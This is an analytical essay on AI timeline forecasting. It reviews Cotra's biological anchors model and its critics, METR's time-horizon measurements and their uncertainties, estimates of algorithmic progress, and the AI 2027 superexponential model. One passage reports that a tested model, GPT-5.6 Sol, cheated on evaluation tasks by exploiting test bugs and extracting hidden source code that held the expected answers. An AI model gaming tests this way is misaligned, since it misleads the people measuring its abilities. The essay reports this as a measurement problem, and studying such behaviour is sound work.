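| Compute per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32-fold | 0.12 | About six orders of magnitude |
| Algorithms | Halve the compute needed every 2 to 3 years | 1.26- to 1.41-fold | 0.10 to 0.15 | One to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |

These inputs lead to a date near the middle of the century. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, so the requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to a quarter of that in 2025, which leaves a gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude. The three trends add up to 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth. Spending reaches its ceiling of about $400 billion around 2042, and growth drops to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. The gap closes in 2044.

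Cotra's full model used the whole distribution for every anchor, and its median was 2052. This was later than the short calculation's result, partly because the model included a 10% chance that no anchor would be enough. According to Epoch AI, the model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

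In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the 2020 results had been close to her overall forecast at the time. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%.

### Where the algorithmic rate came from

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained later open-source image classifiers until each performed as well as AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the study, reports that the compute required halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year.

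She had two further pieces of evidence. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. An older study of six fields of computing, which she knew through Paul Christiano's reading of it, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, for sensible reasons. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, and many researchers were working directly to improve it. Nobody could work on a transformative model in the same way, because none existed, so any efficiency gains would have to carry over from other tasks. A transformative model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

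Cotra acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Of her four main inputs, she had spent the least time on this growth rate. She expected many readers to change it, and some of them to make it faster.

Astral Codex Ten uses a later, rough estimate from Epoch AI of threefold a year, or a halving about every seven and a half months. In orders of magnitude a year, Cotra's rate was about 0.12, the image classifiers' was 0.23, and Epoch AI's is 0.48. Her decision to slow the rate therefore accounts for only about 30% of the shortfall, and the other 70% is the gap between the image classifier study's rate and Epoch AI's.

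Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attributes the low estimate to the task used to measure progress. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, while improving the most advanced AI systems was not. There was a warning sign at the time, because OpenAI had pointed out that hardware became only 11 times cheaper over the period in which algorithms improved 44-fold, whereas Cotra's forecast had the two improving at about the same pace.

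### What the later measurements changed

Two comparisons of forecast and measured growth give different numbers. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox, who updated Davidson's takeoff model in 2025, puts the model's original growth at about 2.5-fold and the measured growth at about 12-fold.

The measured figures are easy to reconcile because both use Epoch AI's data and threefold annual algorithmic progress. Alexander multiplies that by 3.6-fold growth in actual compute, while Crox starts from four- to fivefold growth. Over a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, using a combined annual growth factor of 10.7 rather than 12 changes the wait by about six months.

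Alexander uses 3.6 both for the measured growth in actual compute and for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. The second use is hard to reconcile with their inputs. Cotra's rates from 2025 onwards multiply to 2.5, as shown above. In Davidson's model, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the fraction of computing devoted to training grows 55%, and the world economy grows 3%, which multiply to 1.9. Software adds a factor of about 1.24, and slow gains in hardware bring the total close to 2.5. A higher figure could be right for the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to jump, but 2.5 is the better starting point for the long run. It makes the original error larger, because twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and 22 years at 3.6-fold.

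The rate of algorithmic progress was the largest underestimate, but not the only one. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but neither allowed for developers running their training for longer.

### Whether a better growth rate repairs the forecast

Alexander concludes that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's expectations. As evidence he cites Crox's update, which he describes as Davidson's model recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers and arriving at 2030. But the update made two separate changes, and only one of them concerned growth:

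| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Updating the growth rates before lowering the requirement moves the forecast five or six years earlier. Updating them afterward moves it only three or four. In either order, the new growth rates account for between a third and a half of the total change, and with them alone, Davidson's model still gives a date in the mid-2030s.

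The second change depends on Crox's estimate that companies could use 2024 AI systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Those systems had an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 2.5% to all of them would take slightly less, so Crox put full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's assumption of 10³⁶.

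The evidence for 2.5% is indirect. In 2024 METR found that leading systems could match skilled people on research-engineering tasks with a time budget of roughly four hours. This measures how long a task the systems could handle, not what share of a researcher's work they could take over. Crox treated anything from 1% to 10% as possible and acknowledged that a figure such as 0.25% or 15% would shift the date substantially.

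The headline date of 2030 involves further judgement. Crox expected money and energy to become scarce, so he assumed slower growth in compute and algorithms over the following years. The 2030 date is the mean of three scenarios he worked out in separate spreadsheets: a central one that reached full automation in 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one that reached it in 2026, and a conservative one that reached it in 2035.

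Alexander's claim does better when applied to Cotra's own model, though with a catch. The short calculation that gave 2044 can be run again with other rates:

| Rates used | Gap closes |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2044 |
| Algorithms at the image classifiers' rate (1.7-fold a year), no limit | 2039 |
| Algorithms at threefold a year, limit of three orders of magnitude | 2044 |
| Algorithms at threefold a year, no limit | 2032 |
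| Algorithms at threefold a year, no limit, and actual compute growing 3.6-fold from 2025 | 2030 |

Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms at between one and five orders of magnitude, and the effect of correcting her growth rate depends on that cap. Without a cap, the corrected rate brings the date forward by 12 years, and Alexander is right that this one input caused most of the error. With a cap of three, the middle of her range, faster progress reaches the cap by 2026 and brings the date forward by less than a year. Anyone correcting her rate therefore has to raise the cap as well to move the date much, and there is less evidence for doing so. Threefold annual progress since 2020 adds up to about 2.9 orders of magnitude by 2026, so we can't tell from the record so far whether progress continues past three.

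Nobody can yet check the predicted arrival date against the actual one. Alexander calls Cotra's forecast of 2050 implausible because it is later than other people's current forecasts, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Researchers have measured some of her inputs and found one badly wrong. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but this is much weaker support than agreement with the actual date would be.

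### How the early criticisms have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines". Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on the dispute, picks out two of his arguments as the most persuasive. One is that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all, because the amount of computation in a brain is weak evidence of how much a differently designed machine needs. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, made a related criticism. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main objection was to the report's "ecumenical" approach of averaging the anchors. Cotra's anchors are rival theories with medians 13 orders of magnitude apart, while averaging makes sense for several noisy measurements of one quantity.

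The choice of anchors seems to have done little harm to the forecast. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's result. He can't tell whether this was due to good method or luck.

He adds that differences between horizon lengths matter little in a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude. That depends on how fast compute grows. The short- and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about five years to cross at the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year. At the 2.5-fold growth Cotra assumed, it takes about 13 years, and longer once spending reaches its ceiling, so she was right to worry about horizon length.

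Later work supports a second reason for her worry. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch AI researcher, tentatively concludes that the idea that a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it may be unusable in practice. Horizons are hard to measure, and developers can save compute by other means, such as teaching a model easy tasks before hard ones.

Faster algorithmic progress also means that the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, can be tested sooner than Cotra expected. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below every anchor's median before adjusting for algorithmic progress. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year for five years, such a run would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime anchor's median. No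 transformative model appeared, which is some evidence against that anchor and consistent with the 5% weight Cotra gave it.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a newer objection in a comment on Alexander's 2026 review, and Alexander repeated it in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far human designs lag behind the brain, Cotra had compared machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons suggested that machines would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of them have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

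An estimate meant for 2020 should not fit 2000 and 2040 equally well, because Cotra's own rate of algorithmic progress implies that the requirement falls by about 2.4 orders of magnitude in 20 years. This inconsistency probably has only a modest effect on the forecast, since the neural-network anchors ended up with an adjustment of only one order of magnitude. Alexander said he had not heard the point before and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

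**New paradigms.** Yudkowsky also argued that AI advances through unpredictable changes of method, which no smooth rate of algorithmic progress can represent. If Cotra's framework were right, he wrote, researchers should be able to reproduce any feat of 2021 using techniques from before deep learning and about 50 times as much computing power. He found that absurd, but part of the absurdity may come from the low rate of progress the framework assumed. If algorithms had improved threefold each year from 2012 to 2021, the factor would be about 20,000, which is easier to believe.

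Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the report does proceed as if developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. He still valued it because, he argued, the world will probably go from too little compute to run a brain-sized model to more than enough over the coming century, even on quite conservative estimates. If something else then holds AI back, developers will have strong incentives and several decades to fix it. This defence supports using the model as a rough guide to when compute stops being the obstacle, but gives less support to any particular median.

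Six years on, Alexander judges that no such change of method has occurred and that progress has stayed mostly smooth and measurable. The nearest candidate is test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer, and which sped up the growth of time horizons from around 2024. Alexander considers it too small to count. I think that verdict is debatable, since

 test-time compute brought large gains without the roughly hundredfold increase in training compute that had separated earlier generations of GPT models. On the direction of the error, Yudkowsky was right. He expected AI to arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better, and by Astral Codex Ten's account the first of these is happening.

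The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model rested on one assumption, that Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a rerun of evolution. He added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

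Cotra's rates partly support his argument. Cheaper compute and better algorithms each contribute about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and once spending reaches its ceiling, they supply nearly all the growth. The weak point has turned out to be the input he mentioned in passing, not Moore's law. Alexander credits him with the general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

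About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also argued that her model was overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's typical median forecast. Alexander suggests that if the model had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

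A distribution over the halving time would have needed to be wide to show that the input mattered. Moving the halving time across Cotra's own range, from two years to three, shifts the short calculation only from 2042 to 2046, which makes the input look unimportant. The studies she cited gave halving times from 13 to 36 months. With no limit on total progress, that range gives dates from 2037 to 2046, enough to show that the input deserved more research. Even the wider range would not have given a date as early as 2032, because none of the studies she had found showed algorithms improving as fast as later measurements did.

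## How well the inputs can be measured today

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress largely on one study of image classifiers. Modellers now have much more data. METR has tested dozens of AI systems on tasks that it also gave to people, and developers have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in their own research. The new data has improved estimates of some inputs much more than others. For a given period and set of tasks, the doubling time of the time horizon is fairly well known, but nobody has measured how long a horizon AI would need to automate research.

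### From task results to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each one as passed or failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

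An AI system then attempts every task several times. It usually fails more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the system's chance of success is one half), and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With those values, the system has a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a 1.2-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is a tenth of its 50% time horizon.

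The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can run, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also averages very uneven results. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

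### Why the intervals are wide

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. The shortage of long tasks matters most for the best systems, because estimating a system's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, requires tasks both shorter and longer than that. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with the interval running from 5.3 to 66 hours.

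The problem predates these models. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the earlier suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading systems of 2025 fell. A developer that happened to train its model on similar topics could have raised its score without meaning to.

With so few tasks to constrain the curve, details of the fit can noticeably change the estimated horizons. In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty on steep curves that it had mistakenly included in its calculation. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the same analysis, fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

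Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When the analyst changed all of those failures to successes in one test, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends further into long tasks, where there was little data to constrain it.

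The choice of tasks affected Opus 4.6's measured horizon more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem they contain. METR also calculates that 80% of its estimates of how long tasks take humans are within a factor of four of the true time, and the longest estimates in a noisy list are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

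By June the score also depended on what counted as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method, as when the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The three ways of scoring these attempts gave very different horizons:

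| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since the model did not do the task, but it might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

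### What these errors do to a date

An error in the current horizon affects a forecast less than these intervals suggest. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, overstating it by a factor of two makes the forecast date one doubling time too early. The March correction of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months. Even the factor-of-24 disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol is 4.6 doublings, or 1.1 years at METR's fastest measured pace and 2.5 years at its slowest.

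The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on which years of data the modeller uses. METR gave three doubling times in January 2026: 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196 days for those since 2019. If the horizon is now 16 hours, reaching a milestone of one work-year (2,000 hours) requires a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings. Reaching ten work-years requires just over ten doublings.

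| Data used | Doubling time | Years to one work-year | Years to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. METR reported it for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and noted that its suite could not reliably measure anything higher. If the true figure was 32 hours, every wait in the table is shorter by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

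The choice of period affects the forecast more than statistical error within a period does. The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts one work-year between 2.0 and 3.1 years away. Across the three periods, the wait for one work-year ranges from 1.7 to 3.7 years. Recent data better reflects how developers now build AI, but it covers fewer models and less time, so a few unusual releases can change the trend. A modeller cannot work out how much weight to give the older years by collecting more data of the same kind.

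The measured trend also depends on the set of tasks. The doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old suite and 131 days on its new one. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. This brought the projected date of a one-work-year horizon forward by nearly eight months, although METR had set out only to improve the suite.

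Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for people who failed a task, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The error does not cancel if it varies with task length. For example, METR's strongest professionals may have taken the hardest tasks. If so, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

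A constant doubling time also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which is not quite true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made the trend over those years look faster than the underlying progress. A rough check using only later models gives a doubling about every 113 days, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes and the 320-minute horizon of Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is slower than a doubling every 89 days but much faster than one every 196 days.

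METR has since extended its suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results that include much longer tasks. These tasks move the measurable range past 16 hours, but their lengths are again partly estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about one work-week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to one work-year in 1.7 years and to ten work-years in 2.7 years.

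### From a benchmark to automated research

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, so a system that could do year-long tasks of this kind unaided might still be unable to automate research. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people timed on them start without prior context, as a new employee would, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a January post by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

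OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own records to estimate how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) complete real research tasks there. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

If we treat each group of tasks as having the length at its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's curve gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below a work-week, but the horizon doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's two slower ones.

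Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly mislead forecasters. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, he estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates imply. He also argues that the length of tasks meeting this standard at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted.

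If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the milestone by five doublings, or 1.2 years at 89 days per doubling and 2.7 years at 196. A widening gap would be more serious, because the benchmark's doubling time would then be the wrong growth rate for the forecast. OpenAI's percentages give Naam some support here. By the same rough calculation, its 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie well outside the range of the two groups of tasks.

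Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A threshold of 2,000 hours could therefore mean a year's work for a newcomer or a few months' work for a researcher already on the project, so a modeller has to specify which. Naam's benchmark figure is also an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, rather than a direct measurement by METR.

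A single time horizon can't describe how well AI does AI research, because success varies with the kind of task. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If research needs all three kinds of work, its pace may depend on the one AI does worst.

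Judgement appears to be one such kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on real work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

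These results are evidence against treating today's benchmark horizon as a measure of research ability, but they don't show what horizon would be enough to automate research. The threshold might be one work-year at 50% reliability or one work-month at 99%, and automation might depend on a skill that METR's main suite does not test. Modellers have no measurement that distinguishes these possibilities, so they choose the threshold by judgement.

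### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Compute-based models need a rate of algorithmic progress, and recent estimates of it vary much more than the doubling times do. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 to fit an equation that predicts a model's skill at predicting text from its size, its training data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of skill halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold drop each year.

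Predicting text is a narrow measure of what AI can do. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used a broader one that put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined how much less compute later models needed to match capabilities that others had already reached. It estimated a reduction of 16- to 60-fold a year.

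The earlier example of a 12-order-of-magnitude gap shows what is at stake. If actual compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as it has recently, the waits are:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 11.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, central figure | 6 | 9.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, full range | 1 to 50 | 21.6 to 5.3 |
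| MIRI team, 2025 | 16 to 60 | 6.8 to 5.1 |

These estimates partly measure different things. A developer who is catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work, and can often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Neither helps the first developer to reach a new capability, which is what most timeline models forecast, so the MIRI rate is probably too high for those models. The threefold rate may be too low, because it omits improvements that make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text. A modeller also can't change the rate alone. If the threshold is defined in terms of 2020 methods, a faster rate since 2020 means that AI is already closer to it.

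### What more data could settle

More money and effort could reduce some of this uncertainty. Timing more people on long tasks would narrow the intervals, though three attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work and may all fail. Tests that are harder to cheat on would make results like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol much less ambiguous. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers could train models with old and new methods on the same data and compare the compute each needs, instead of inferring the saving from published scores.

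Companies keep other useful data private. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. This speed-up is an input to every model with a feedback loop. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the figure. A co-founder said the evidence could have helped competitors. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The missing evidence might show how much was due to AI instead.

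Past data cannot show whether a trend will continue, however precisely researchers measure it, and this is true of both superexponential growth and a constant doubling time. The time horizon at which AI can automate research is hard to determine for a different reason, because measuring it directly requires AI that has already automated research. Evidence may accumulate before then if developers report how much research speeds up as horizons lengthen. Setting this threshold at ten work-years instead of one adds between 0.8 and 1.8 years to the forecast, and without such evidence, timing more tasks would not show which threshold is right.

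## How the assumed shape of progress can fix the answer: the AI 2027 model

If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, raising the threshold from one work-year to ten delays the milestone by 15 months. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the same change can delay it by less than four months. The AI 2027 timelines model, which AI Futures published in April 2025, gives nearly equal weight to these two shapes of progress, and its authors and critics have argued about the choice since.

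### How the April 2025 model works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes two methods for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons at 80% success. It starts from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it found for the period since 2024.

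The two forecasters disagreed widely about the threshold. Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of working time (about 250 hours), and Eli Lifland put it at 10 years (about 20,000 hours). Lifland chose the higher figure because he thought a system would need a much longer horizon on METR's tasks than on real work at an AI company.

Neither forecaster was sure how the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The Monte Carlo simulation drew one of these three shapes for each run, along with a threshold and a first doubling time. It kept the starting horizon and the 10% change per doubling fixed.

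The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to qualify as a superhuman coder, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also shortens the remaining time to account for AI's growing help with research.

### A wait that cannot exceed 45 months

In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. The time for n doublings, before any help from AI, is:

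T = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying this sum by 0.9 produces almost the same series, moved along by one term. Subtracting the new series from the original cancels everything except the two ends:

0.1 × T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

T = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so T approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Going from 15 minutes to 10 work-years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings, which takes 37 months, compared with 73 months if the doubling time is constant.

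| Start and threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes to 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 work-years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

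Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. The superexponential curve therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to the threshold, which nobody knows how to measure.

The forecast instead depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten, which is no better known. Lifland's threshold is 51 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and 28 months away if each takes 15% less. The April model used 10% in every superexponential run.

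### From months of progress to calendar months

The times in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. To convert them to calendar time, the model treats half of AI progress as coming from algorithms and half from compute, and lets AI speed up only the algorithmic half:

pace of progress = (research multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

The model starts with a multiplier of roughly 1.1, which means that algorithms improve 10% faster because of AI. Lifland's central estimate of the multiplier when the superhuman coder arrives is 8.5, and Jurkovic's is 5.5. Between those two points, the multiplier grows exponentially with the share of the distance covered.

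With Lifland's central estimates, the superexponential path would take 41 months at the 2024 pace of progress, including the four months for speed and cost. But progress accelerates from 1.05 to 4.75 times that pace, so the path takes about 21 calendar months. The superhuman coder then arrives around the start of 2027, in line with the January 2027 date that AI Futures later gave for this version of the model with every parameter at its median. With a constant doubling time, the date was September 2028.

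The speed-up applies to every run, so even the runs labelled "exponential" are superexponential in calendar time. The authors later agreed that the original write-up should have made this clear.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The most detailed criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. It derives the 45-month limit and reports a test in which a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

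The last row of the table explains both results. The superexponential runs need only eight more months of progress to make up the difference, so they still produce a peak in the near future. The runs with a constant doubling time need 13 more years, which moves the median later.

In its long December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepts the arithmetic but argues that the test changes only one of two linked inputs. On a superexponential curve, each past doubling took longer than the one after it, so if doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, they must have taken far longer at 15 nanoseconds.

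By the same formula, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 159 years. Changing both inputs removes the absurd result, so the nanosecond test is a poor guide to what the authors would have forecast in a world with much weaker AI. The test does show that once a modeller has chosen the superexponential curve, the first doubling time and the shortening rate almost completely determine the date.

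The dispute matters less for realistic errors. Halving METR's figure for the starting horizon adds 0.8 months to the superexponential path to 10 work-years if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, and five months if the whole curve shifts as the authors recommend.

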